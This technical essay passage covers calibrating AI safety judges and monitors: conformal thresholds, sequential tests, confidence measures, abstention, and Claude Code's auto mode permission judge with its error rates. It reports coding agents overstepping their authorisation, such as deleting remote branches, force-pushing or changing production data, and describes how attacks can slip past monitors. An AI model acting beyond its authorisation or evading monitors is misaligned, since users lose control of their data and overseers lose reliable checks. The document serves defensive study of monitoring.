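To see why this works, let *j* be the largest whole number for which *j*/(*n* + 1) is at most ε. The rule lets the monitor flag *j* − 1 of the calibration responses, so λ is the *j*-th smallest of their minimum scores. The monitor flags a new harmless response only if its minimum score ranks among the bottom *j* of all *n* + 1. If the responses are exchangeable, meaning every ordering of them is equally likely, the new response is equally likely to have any rank. Its chance of being a false alarm is therefore at most *j*/(*n* + 1), which is at most ε.

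Suppose the lowest scores of ten harmless responses are 0.31, 0.42, 0.55, 0.63, 0.70, 0.78, 0.84, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.95, and we want at most 20% false alarms.

| Threshold | Calibration responses flagged | Rate with the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 0 of 10 | 1/11, or 9% |
| 0.42 | 1 of 10 | 2/11, or 18% |
| 0.55 | 2 of 10 | 3/11, or 27% |

The rule sets the threshold at 0.42. Without the correction, 0.55 would seem to meet the limit, but on average it would flag 27% of new harmless responses. At 0.42, a harmful response that scores 0.90, 0.61 and 0.38 triggers an alarm at the third step, but one whose score never falls below 0.45 does not.

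### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee is that the false-positive rate is at most ε on average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, so the rate for any particular set can be higher. With ten responses per set and ε = 20%, about 38% of sets give a threshold whose true false-positive rate is above 20%.

Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which keeps the rate below ε for all but a chosen share of calibration sets. It needs more data and gives a more cautious threshold. For a limit of 1%, the average guarantee needs at least 99 harmless responses, while the stricter version needs at least 299 for 95% confidence.

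Both versions also average over all harmless responses. Suppose 5% of harmless questions are about computer security, and the monitor interrupts 80% of the answers to these but only 1% of the others. Its overall false-positive rate is just under 5%. It would meet a 5% limit but be almost useless to security engineers.

A limit on false alarms doesn't limit how much harm gets through. The same method can limit missed harms if the operator calibrates on harmful responses and picks the smallest threshold that keeps misses below a set rate. This version is probably more useful for a safety judge when a missed harm is 50 times as bad as a needless block. But in Schirmer and colleagues' tests, low limits on misses led to many false alarms. Once the operator fixes one error rate, the quality of the scores determines the other.

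### Repeated checks and e-valuator

If each check had a 1% chance of flagging a harmless response and the checks were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 100 checks would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Successive scores for the same response are closely related, so the real increase is smaller, but extra checks can never reduce the chance of a false alarm. The CRC Monitor accounts for repeated checks by calibrating on the lowest score from the whole response.

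Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, deal with the problem by using a sequential test, which remains valid however often someone looks at the evidence. Their method, e-valuator, watches an agent and tries to detect runs that will fail. It computes

$$M_t=\frac{p_{\text{fail}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_{\text{succeed}}(s_1,\dots,s_t)}$$

which measures how much more likely the whole history of scores is in a failing run than in a successful one. By a result called Ville's inequality, a run that will succeed has at most an α chance of ever reaching *M*ₜ = 1/α. For such a run, *M*ₜ behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and plays a fair game without borrowing. The gambler has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching $20, because otherwise they could expect to profit from a fair game.

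Nobody knows the two probabilities, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio with a small classifier for each step. Because estimation errors can break Ville's guarantee, they set the threshold using a separate set of successful runs, taking the highest *M*ₜ from each, much as the CRC Monitor uses lowest scores. The main remaining difference is that e-valuator uses the whole history of scores, while the CRC Monitor uses only the latest one.

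Calibrated scores alone don't limit false alarms. Suppose 99% of runs have a score of 0.005, the rest have a score of 0.5, and these scores are the true chances of success. An operator who wants to flag at most 1% of successful runs might flag every run that scores below 0.01. But about half of the successful runs have the low score, so this rule flags about half of them.

### How close the simpler monitor came

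Schirmer and colleagues compared the two methods on mathematics and harmful content. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of their work, gives these results for a 20% limit on false alarms. Each cell shows the CRC Monitor's result first and e-valuator's second.

| Test | Bad outputs caught | Average share of the output before the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80%, 80% | 35%, 40% |
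| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75%, 76% | 40%, 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5%, 99.5% | 14%, 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | 32%, 54% | 26%, 55% |

The simpler method did about as well on three of the four tests. On Red Teaming, a set of conversations in which people tried to make a chatbot misbehave, it missed far more cases. On average, its alarms came earlier there, but that average covers only the conversations each monitor caught, so a monitor that catches only the obvious cases can look faster for that reason alone.

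Sadhuka and colleagues had found a larger gap in their own tests on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. When up to 40% of successful runs could be flagged, e-valuator caught 78% of failing runs, and a single calibrated threshold caught 36%. The single threshold flagged only 12% of successful runs. One possible reason is that the scores were probabilities that a language model had written as text. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that stated confidence can be so coarse that error rates change in steps, which makes them hard to control precisely. If many runs share the same score, moving the threshold up one step may flag more successful runs than the limit allows.

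The history of scores seems to help most when the individual scores are poor. On FineHarm, the scores came from a Streaming Content Monitor trained for prefixes, and both methods caught nearly everything. On Red Teaming, they came from Llama Guard, a general guard model. In mathematics, when Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate scoring model with the writing model's own token probabilities, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to around 50% at a 30% limit. An operator should therefore improve the scores before trying a more complicated test.

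A 20% limit on false alarms is also too high for most live systems. If 100 of 10,000 responses are harmful, a monitor at that limit could interrupt 1,980 harmless responses to catch fewer than 100 harmful ones. It is harder for a monitor to be useful at a lower limit. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) cites tests on agents in which monitors that ranked runs well did not necessarily give useful first alerts at low false-alarm rates.

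### Stopping a judge's own reasoning

The same methods can determine when a judge may stop reasoning. The prefix is then the judge's own unfinished trace, and the system compares the confidence of each checkpoint verdict with a threshold. Unlike stopping by expected value, this does not require the confidence to be an accurate probability, because the system's designers can measure the judge's error rate at each threshold on labelled examples.

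*Conformal Thinking* (Wang, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds. The model answers when its confidence passes the upper one and gives up when its confidence falls below the lower one. The lower threshold rises as the model uses more tokens, so the model has to keep making progress.

The thresholds were calibrated on 50 competition mathematics problems in each of 40 random splits of the data. The error rate on the remaining problems stayed within the limit when the thresholds were corrected for the small sample, but often exceeded it when they were not. The lower threshold saved the most tokens when many of the problems were too hard for the model.

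A trained stopping rule sometimes saves fewer tokens than a fixed token limit. Dong, Qin and Shah (2026), in *When Does Learning to Stop Help?*, compared the two while capping the share of questions that full reasoning answers correctly but early stopping does not. Across 15 combinations of model and task, the trained rule saved an average of 22.7% of tokens and the fixed limit 20.5%. With the cap at 5% and the model Qwen3-32B, the trained rule saved 17.0 percentage points more than the fixed limit on school arithmetic but 14.3 points less on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions.

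Early stopping also breaks conformal risk control's assumption that the error rate moves in only one direction as the threshold rises. This assumption always holds for alarms, because a higher threshold can only flag more responses. But a stricter stopping threshold makes a judge reason for longer, which can turn a right verdict into a wrong one. *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) found such reversals in many of its models and datasets. It therefore used Learn-then-Test, which tests candidate thresholds statistically and doesn't need the assumption. Dong and colleagues also use this method, while Wang and colleagues assume that the reversals don't occur.

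A single error limit across all commands would be dangerous for a safety judge. If 1% of commands are harmful, a stopping rule could allow every harmful command that full reasoning would have blocked, and those errors would affect at most 1% of all commands, well within a 5% limit. The developer should set a separate limit for harmful commands, or let the judge stop early only to block. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Dong and colleagues tested a safety judge. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) applies conformal risk control to reasoning under a hard token budget, a setting closer to that of a judge with a deadline.

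### New and adversarial inputs

The main objection to these guarantees is that they assume future inputs will resemble the calibration data. Dong and colleagues tested this by calibrating stopping rules on one benchmark and using them on another. In 18 of 44 pairs, the rules lost more than the permitted 5% of questions. Recalibrating on the new benchmark brought the losses under the limit in every pair.

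Wang and colleagues had better results when they moved thresholds between mathematics and science questions, as the corrected thresholds stayed within the limit. This may be because a small calibration set makes the thresholds cautious, which leaves some room for error. But thresholds calibrated on short traces, especially the lower threshold, were less reliable on long ones.

Dong and colleagues recommend regularly running full reasoning on a labelled sample of live traffic and recalibrating if the losses exceed the limit. This can detect gradual changes, but an attacker may need only one harmful command to get through before the next check.

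An attack breaks the guarantee on missed harms but not necessarily the one on false alarms, because the attacker changes only the harmful inputs. A monitor could therefore stay within its 5% limit on false alarms while missing every attack, and an operator who tracked only false alarms wouldn't notice.

Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor is only as robust to attack as the model that supplies its scores. They suggest combining several scores or running further checks after an alarm, though the latter can't help with an attack that never triggers an alarm. Their Red Teaming test includes real attacks, but the calibration and test conversations came from the same collection. A harder test would let attackers see the scores and the threshold and adapt to them.

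## Whether a judge's scores can be trusted as probabilities

Suppose the deadline for the branch deletion arrives, and the system forces a verdict from the half-finished trace and gets "allow". With the penalties set earlier, the command should run only if the probability of harm is below 1/51, so it matters whether the judge is 60% or 99% sure, which the verdict alone doesn't show. A judge that finishes should report its confidence too, but an interrupted judge has more need to, because it may not have reached the point that decides the case.

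A judge's confidence also has to be calibrated when it is interrupted. For example, suppose a judge has ten seconds for each of 1,000 commands. It finishes 900 in time and gets 95% of them right. On the other 100, the system forces a verdict, which is right 70% of the time. If the judge's confidence is 92.5% every time, it looks perfectly calibrated over all 1,000 commands, but it overstates its accuracy by 22.5 points on the interrupted ones. An engineer should therefore measure calibration separately at each stopping point, using only the items still unfinished there.

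### Two measures of calibration

The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts verdicts into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The Brier score is the squared error from the training rewards above, averaged over all verdicts. For *N* verdicts, they are

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}_b-\text{conf}_b\bigr|,\qquad \text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i-c_i)^2$$

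where *n*_b is the number of verdicts in group *b*, *q*ᵢ the confidence in verdict *i*, and *c*ᵢ is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both. Here are three judges that each get eight of ten verdicts right.

| Judge | Confidence | Right verdicts | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on five, 95% on five | 3 of 5, 5 of 5 | 0.025 | 0.121 |
| B | 95% on all ten | 8 of 10 | 0.150 | 0.183 |
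| C | 80% on all ten | 8 of 10 | 0 | 0.160 |

Judge A's first group has no gap and its second has a gap of 0.05. Each group holds half the verdicts, so the ECE is 0.025. For the Brier score, the three correct verdicts at 60% add 0.16 each, the two wrong ones add 0.36 each, and the five at 95% add 0.0025 each. The total is 1.2125, or about 0.121 per verdict. Judge B does worse mainly because each of its two mistakes adds 0.9025.

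If the system refers every verdict below 90% to the user, it catches both of A's mistakes and neither of B's. C has a perfect ECE, but its confidence can't separate correct verdicts from wrong ones, so the system has to refer all of them or none. The Brier score reflects this difference, since A's is lower than C's. The ten verdicts here only illustrate the arithmetic, and measuring a real judge would take far more.

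Neither measure shows which kind of mistake a judge makes. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested moderation models on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven safety benchmarks. OLMo-2-7B had an ECE of 0.127, one of the lowest among the general-purpose models, but missed 54% of the harmful items. A good classifier can also be badly calibrated. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) counts how often guard models are wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard, one of the strongest classifiers tested, made these errors much more often than the researchers' own LLaDA-Guard.

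Calibration also depends on how common harm is. On a test set like Hu's, a calibrated score of 0.5 means that half of the items with that score are harmful. If only 1% of live commands are harmful, and harmful and harmless commands otherwise resemble those in the test, a score of 0.5 means a 1% chance of harm. The blocking threshold of 1/51 would then correspond to a test score of about 0.66.

### Apollo Research's test of 16 judges

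The largest comparison of judges' scores for coding agents is Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026). Apollo, an AI safety organisation, took real coding sessions and had a language model insert one of five types of failure into each: exposed credentials, exposed personal data, ignored instructions, unwanted deletions, or other safety or security problems. Filtering out implausible sessions left 2,904. Sixteen judge models scored each session for severity from 1 (no issue) to 10 (catastrophic, irreversible harm). Each judge saw the whole session and a rubric for the relevant type of failure, but not what had been inserted or where.

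Apollo compared these scores with reference scores from a longer process, in which several models were given information about the inserted failure and scored each session, then reviewed and corrected the scores. It measured agreement with Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the judge ranks sessions in the same order as the reference, and mean absolute error, which is the average distance between the two scores. A judge that scores every session two points too low has a correlation of 1 and a mean absolute error of 2.

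The best single judge by ranking was Claude Opus 4.8, with a correlation of 0.90. But judges that ranked sessions similarly could use the scale very differently. In one session, an agent asked only to fix a bug and write tests ran a full production pipeline, changing production data in ways that were hard to reverse. The reference score was 8, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the session 2, Opus 4.8 gave it 5 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. In another session, an agent committed a website token that is public by design. The reference score was 2, but Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the session 1 and GPT-5.5 gave it 7. An alert set to trigger at 7 or above would miss the first case with either Claude model and raise a needless alarm in the second with GPT-5.5.

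An operator could correct a constant offset by moving the threshold, but some of the biases are harder to fix because they depend on context. Claude models often found the violation but discounted it when the session looked like local development work. Gemini 3.5 Flash often scored whether the agent had completed its task. A branch clean-up can easily look like routine work, although unwanted deletions were among the easiest failures for nearly every judge to score.

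Thinking before the answer raised small models' correlation by 0.06 to 0.09. The strongest models barely changed, and Opus 4.8 reached a correlation of 0.89 without thinking. Apollo Research suggests that the required written rationale already provides most of the benefit, so "no thinking" still includes some reasoning. The first score typically appeared 60 to 80% of the way through the output, so a judge stopped halfway would usually have no score, even with thinking off. This doesn't matter in Apollo's setting, where the judges review finished sessions in batches, but a judge with a deadline would need a different output format.

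The study can't show whether any judge's scores work as probabilities, because the judges rated severity instead. A severity of 8 means serious harm, not an 80% chance of harm. To use such scores for blocking, an operator would have to measure, for each judge, how often commands with each score were unacceptable. The reference scores also come from language models, so a judge could do well by sharing their mistakes, although Apollo's staff agreed with the reference in 99 of 100 cases that they checked by hand. Only 45 sessions had a reference score of 10, so the results provide little evidence about the worst failures.

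### Three sources of confidence

A system can ask the judge to state a number, read the probability of the verdict token, or run the judge several times and count how often the verdicts agree. Since a verdict can be spelled in several ways, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that express each verdict. For a safety judge, this gives

$$q(\text{block})=\frac{P_{\text{block}}}{P_{\text{block}}+P_{\text{allow}}}$$

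If the tokens for "block" have a total probability of 0.60 and those for "allow" 0.20, the result is 0.60 / (0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. The result is also 0.75 if the totals are 0.06 and 0.02, even though the model would then most likely write something else. The system should check for this, because Villuri and colleagues found that three Qwen3 judges didn't begin with a verdict on 12 to 49% of pairs.

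Hu compared all three sources on the same items. The ranking columns give the average error rate as the system accepts more verdicts, starting with the most confident, so lower is better.

| Model | ECE, token | ECE, stated | Ranking, token | Ranking, stated | Ranking, five samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.126 | 0.088 | 0.048 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.168 | 0.105 | 0.082 | 0.097 | 0.163 |
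| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.368 | 0.189 | 0.300 | 0.329 | 0.427 |

In all six general-purpose models, the stated number was better calibrated, but the token probability was better at separating right verdicts from wrong ones. That favours the token probability, because poor calibration is easier to fix than poor ranking. The usual fix, temperature scaling, divides the log-odds by a number *T* fitted on labelled items, which leaves the ranking unchanged. For Mistral-7B, *T* was 5.7, which turns a probability of 99% into 69%. Hu found that temperature scaling cut the ECE of token probabilities by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. In five of the six models, this made it lower than the ECE of the uncorrected stated number.

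Under a hard deadline, the token probability is the fastest to get because it takes only one step after the system forces a verdict. A stated number takes a few more tokens. Agreement between samples is mostly impractical unless the system starts several runs in parallel, which multiplies the computation. Drawing several short answers from one unfinished trace would take less computation, but they would all share that trace's mistakes. A few samples can also easily miss a small risk. If a judge would block a command on 5% of its runs, five runs will all allow it 77% of the time.

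Using token probabilities is the fastest option, but the provider may not make them available. Hu could not get them for GPT-5.4-mini, a reasoning model, because OpenAI's interface hides them. An operator without them could have the model state a number in a short call without reasoning, then use that number if the longer call doesn't finish.

### What longer reasoning does to confidence

Token probabilities are also less useful after written reasoning, because the reasoning tends to settle the verdict before the judge gives it. Across 279 responses in *Cherry-pick Override*, the probability of the chosen verdict never fell below 0.99998. Na tested a reasoning guard and found that 99.8% of its scores were at 0 or 1. Na's own guard, which doesn't reason, had an expected calibration error of 4.3%, or 1.5% after temperature scaling.

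Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this effect in judges that scored answers from 1 to 9. They rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the standard deviation of each judge's probability distribution over them. When GPT-4o scored single answers on RewardBench, the average standard deviation was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 when it gave a brief explanation first. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average fell from 0.101 to 0.060.

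The lost spread contained useful information. When Llama-3.1-8B's scores were taken from the average of the distribution instead of the most likely score, it chose the better answer 79.3% of the time without reasoning and 72.7% with it. On the safety questions, it was right 80.8% of the time without reasoning and 73.0% with it. Reasoning hardly changed GPT-4o's accuracy there (89.7% without and 90.3% with). Removing the reasoning does not always help, because small judges often needed it when they had to name the better of two answers directly.

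Token probabilities can still be useful after a judge reasons. Hu also tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons before it decides. It was wrong on 18.5% of items, so its ECE would have been 0.185 if all its probabilities had been 1. Its actual ECE was 0.109, so at least some of its probabilities were below 1 even after reasoning.

Reasoning often makes a model's stated confidence better calibrated. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models with versions that don't reason at length, on six sets of questions. The models chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". The reasoning models were better calibrated on every measure in 33 of the 36 comparisons. On one set, GLM-Z1 was better calibrated than its counterpart despite being 7 points less accurate.

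They also stopped the reasoning after every tenth of the trace and asked for an answer and a confidence, which is close to what an interrupted judge would have to provide. The reasoning models' Brier scores improved steadily as the trace went on. With no reasoning, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy on trivia questions was 69.7%, compared with 72.7% for a full trace, but its ECE was 0.150 instead of 0.042. So an early verdict can be nearly as accurate as a late one while its confidence is much less reliable. A correction fitted on finished traces would then be wrong for interrupted ones.

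The benefit of reasoning seems to come from considering alternatives. When Yoon and colleagues removed the parts of the trace where the model explored other answers or backtracked, ECE on the trivia questions rose to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning. Making the models reason for longer than they normally would didn't reliably help.

Other studies found that longer reasoning causes overconfidence. In *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025), deeper reasoning made two models more accurate at first. As accuracy levelled off, their confidence kept rising, including on questions they got wrong. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) gave models statements from climate reports and asked how confident the scientists had been in each, on a four-level scale. With larger thinking budgets, Gemini 2.5 Flash increasingly overrated the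 scientists' confidence. At its best budget, it was right on 45.0% of statements, the same as the older Gemini 1.5 Pro without reasoning. However, this task tests whether a model can estimate experts' confidence, not whether it knows how likely its own answer is to be right.

In *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) also argue that long reasoning leads to overconfidence, but their evidence is weak. They used 47 trick questions and could score only 574 of 1,368 responses. For Llama-3.1-8B, they report that ECE improves from 0.104 to 0.015 as the reasoning budget grows, but also that average confidence exceeds accuracy by more than 0.25 at every budget. ECE can't be smaller than that gap, so the two results can't both be right for the same answers.

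The stronger results on each side are compatible. Calibration may improve while a model is still weighing alternatives, then get worse once it has settled on an answer and only adds support for it. If so, a judge could be badly calibrated both when the system cuts it off early and when it has a very large budget.

The pattern also depends on how the developer trained the model. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that in models trained on example traces, confidence was informative through much of the trace and most informative near the end. After reinforcement learning, it could be uninformative early. In one model trained by a third method, it was informative early, but later, higher confidence was associated with wrong answers. The paper therefore recommends using confidence to stop a trace only in the part where tests have shown it to be reliable. A new version of a judge needs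 these tests again, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

### Abstention as a third verdict

A calibrated probability also lets the system decide when to give a third verdict, abstaining, for example by asking the user. Suppose asking has a loss of 0.3 and the user always answers correctly. With the earlier losses for missed harms and needless blocks, allowing is best when the probability of harm is below 0.6%, blocking is best when it is above 70%, and asking is best in between. At the earlier estimate of 10% for the branch deletion, asking has a loss of 0.3 and blocking an expected loss of 0.9. If the user doesn't answer in time, the default verdict still applies.

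Having the system make this choice from the judge's score is safer than relying on the judge to say that it doesn't know. *Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-32B declined to answer 2,492 times on two sets of factual questions. A version trained on reasoning traces declined only 76 times, although it was at most 2 percentage points more accurate on either set.

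*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) describes a judge that checks answers to factual questions and can abstain. The judge first rules from its own knowledge. If its token probabilities show too much uncertainty, the system searches the web and the judge rules again with the results. If it is still too uncertain, it abstains. The operator sets a limit on the share of accepted verdicts that may be wrong, and the system uses labelled questions to choose the two uncertainty thresholds.

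For each pair of thresholds, the system counts the accepted verdicts and the errors among them. It then calculates a Clopper–Pearson upper bound, the highest true error rate still plausible at 95% confidence. For example, if 4 of 100 accepted verdicts are wrong, the bound is 8.9%, which meets a 10% limit but not a 5% one. Meeting a 5% limit takes at least 59 accepted verdicts, even if none are wrong. The system uses the pair that accepts the most verdicts while meeting the limit.

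The table shows the share of cases that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge left undecided when it checked answers from a smaller Qwen3 model.

| Limit on wrong verdicts | Undecided, TriviaQA | Undecided, HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 79% | 98% |
| 10% | 22% | 74% |
| 15% | 2% | 36% |
| 20% | 0% | 14% |

Without the web search, the judge would have left 13% of TriviaQA and 65% of HotpotQA undecided at the 20% limit. However, more evidence made judges more uncertain in 14 to 29% of cases. For the branch deletion, the equivalent of a web search might be to look through the session for a message that covers the remote branches. If the deadline arrives during that search, the system has only its first verdict, which was already too uncertain to accept.

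Average error rates stayed within the limit for every combination of models and questions that Badshah and colleagues tested. But their basic guarantee applies only to thresholds fixed in advance. Searching through many pairs of thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck, so they also offer a stricter version that corrects for the search. Their limit counts all errors equally, so a safety judge would need a separate limit on missed harms, as with the conformal thresholds for monitors.

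Abstention helps more when a judge is less confident in its wrong verdicts than in its right ones. When Na's guard referred the least confident half of its cases elsewhere, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. In Hu's tests, doing the same with OLMo-2-7B lowered its error rate only from 32.2% to 24.7%.

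## Claude Code's auto mode: a fast verdict followed by a reasoned one

In Claude Code's auto mode, a judge approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. It gives a quick verdict before it reasons. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the mode in March as a trial for team customers. In August, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), it became the default on individual and team plans, and in October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Anthropic's current documentation lists it as the built-in default for interactive sessions on every plan.

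Anthropic built auto mode because people who have to confirm every command tend to become inattentive. Users approved 93% of permission prompts in March and 97% in August.

### What reaches the judge

Many actions never reach the judge. The user's permission rules apply first, except that auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code. Claude Code then lets the agent read and search files without a check. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project unchecked, because version control makes those edits easy to review and undo. The judge checks most of the remaining actions, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and tasks that the agent hands to other agents.

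The judge reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's commands. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something it shouldn't, or the commands' output, which could include instructions planted in a file or web page. In the branch example, it sees the request to "clean up old branches" and the command that deletes them, but not the list of branches the server returned.

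Anthropic also tested showing the judge different information. The judge did worse on dangerous actions from real sessions when it also saw the agent's explanations and the command results. A judge that saw only the commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

Some extra context helps when Claude Code collects it itself. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, Claude Code now checks for any and shows the judge the result. Anthropic made this kind of change after Apollo Research tested the judge with synthetic attacks. The judge's miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%, although in a held-out set it missed about 2% of the attacks it had caught before.

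### Two instructions at the end of one prompt

Auto mode's first stage writes a single token, yes or no, and is instructed to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the command, the command runs. If it does, a second stage reasons about the same material and gives the final verdict. OpenAI's Safety Reasoner similarly runs after faster classifiers.

The prompts for the two stages differ only in the last instruction, which asks for either an immediate answer or careful reasoning. The server can therefore reuse nearly all of its cached work. If the policy and the session take up 20,000 tokens and the last instruction takes up 100, the second stage processes about 100 new tokens before it starts reasoning, instead of 20,100. NVIDIA's dual-mode guard does not reduce processing in this way.

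The reasoning still takes time, but few commands need it. If the first stage took half a second, the second took five seconds, and the first stage flagged 8.5% of harmless commands, a harmless command would wait 0.9 seconds on average, compared with about five seconds if the judge always reasoned.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

In March, Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for both stages together. It measured them on three sets of actions: 10,000 from its employees' ordinary work, 52 real cases in which the agent was overeager, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send private data outside the company. An overeager agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised, as in the branch deletion.

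| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions let through | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data-theft attempts let through | 1.8% | 5.7% |

For every 10,000 harmless actions, the judge would block about 850 if the second stage never ran, and about 40 if it always did. But the early verdict has higher recall than the reasoned one. The second stage reviews only what the first has flagged, so it can remove false alarms but can't catch anything the first stage missed, and it adds a miss whenever it clears a harmful action.

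The first stage catches more harmful actions partly because Anthropic tuned it to block more, so the difference doesn't show that reasoning makes the judge worse at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. The second stage clears about 95% of the harmless actions it receives, but only about 11% of the overeager ones and 4% of the data-theft attempts. To find out whether reasoning makes the judge better at telling them apart, Anthropic would have to compare the stages at the same false-positive rate, as Na and the Apple researchers did with their classifiers.

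The size of the loss in recall is uncertain. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 overeager actions, so its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The data-theft figure is more precise, with an interval of about 4% to 7%, but those attempts are synthetic. The March judge ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the default is now Claude Sonnet 5, so current rates may differ.

Whether the second stage is worth running depends on how rare harmful actions are. Using the earlier losses of 1 for a needless block and 50 for a missed harm, the second stage lowers the expected loss by 0.081 for each harmless action and raises it by 5.2 for each overeager one. Leaving aside the delay, it is worth running if harmless actions outnumber overeager ones by more than about 64 to 1. If the true miss rate were 30%, the threshold would be about 144 to 1. Ordinary coding probably exceeds both ratios easily, but a session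 in which someone has hijacked the agent might not.

### Consent that doesn't cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge identified that the command would overwrite shared history or delete something, but accepted weak evidence that the user had agreed to it. For example, when a user asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), the judge treated this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the history on the server. In other cases, it treated one earlier approval as permission for similar actions. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but found no change that was worth its side effects.

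This may partly explain why the second stage misses more. A judge that reasons has more opportunity to mistake a remark for permission, which turns a correct block into a wrong approval. In the branch example, it might decide that "old branches" includes the remote ones because the user didn't exclude them.

Under the current rules in Anthropic's documentation, a user who wants to clear a block has to name both the action and what makes it dangerous, such as the branch a force-push would overwrite. The approval normally covers one action. Anthropic's configuration guide also describes a category of hard rules that no user request can override. The built-in hard rule covers data theft, so the judge should no longer have to decide whether the user agreed to those actions. The 5.7% miss rate predates the August post that describes this category.

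Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested how much the judge's verdicts depend on the user's wording. They gave Claude Code 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting branches, many of them with incomplete requests. One request was to delete old files from a range of experiments, but it omitted that only the user's own files should be deleted. The judge blocked 11 of the 24 actions that went beyond the intended scope (46%) and 19 of the 52 that stayed within it (37%). These rates are too close to show that it could tell the two groups apart.

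These cases were harder than ordinary work, and often no judge could have got them right. Across the three coding agents in the study, 132 of 143 out-of-scope actions broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in any command's output. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating the permitted scope and reran the judge on the same actions. Its miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false-positive rate from 42% to 2%. Moving between the first and second stages only trades one kind of error for the other, whereas a clearer request reduced both. However, the added sentences came from the benchmark's answer key, and real users would often leave something out.

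The judge's verdicts also varied in the test. It ruled three times on the same 24 out-of-scope actions with the original requests, and approved 13, 10 and 16. Some mistakes remained even when the scope was clear. Of the eight false alarms left for Claude Code, three were deletions of remote branches that the request had authorised.

### Why a false alarm does little harm

When the judge blocks a command, the agent keeps working. Claude Code sends the agent the reason for the block and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. In the branch example, the agent could delete the local branches and ask the user about the remote ones. A false alarm therefore usually results in only one retry.

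After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This stops an agent from pushing repeatedly towards something the user wouldn't want, but false alarms also count towards these limits, so they cause little disruption only while they are rare. If the first stage's flags were final, a session would reach 20 false alarms after about 235 harmless actions on average. With both stages, it takes about 5,000.

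In March, Claude Code ended an unattended run that reached either limit, because there was nobody to ask. Now the blocked action doesn't run, but the agent continues with its other work.

### How it compares with people

Anthropic compared the judge with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. In each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 (89%).

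| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both the testers and auto mode would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943. The testers also became less careful during a session, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the judge's rate stayed the same.

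These results are good evidence that people who click through prompts miss a lot, but weaker evidence about the judge. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose from a mistake. The commands were clearly dangerous and came from the researchers, so the study probably didn't test the judge's main weakness, which is deciding what the user has agreed to. The comparison also leaves out false alarms, so a judge that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

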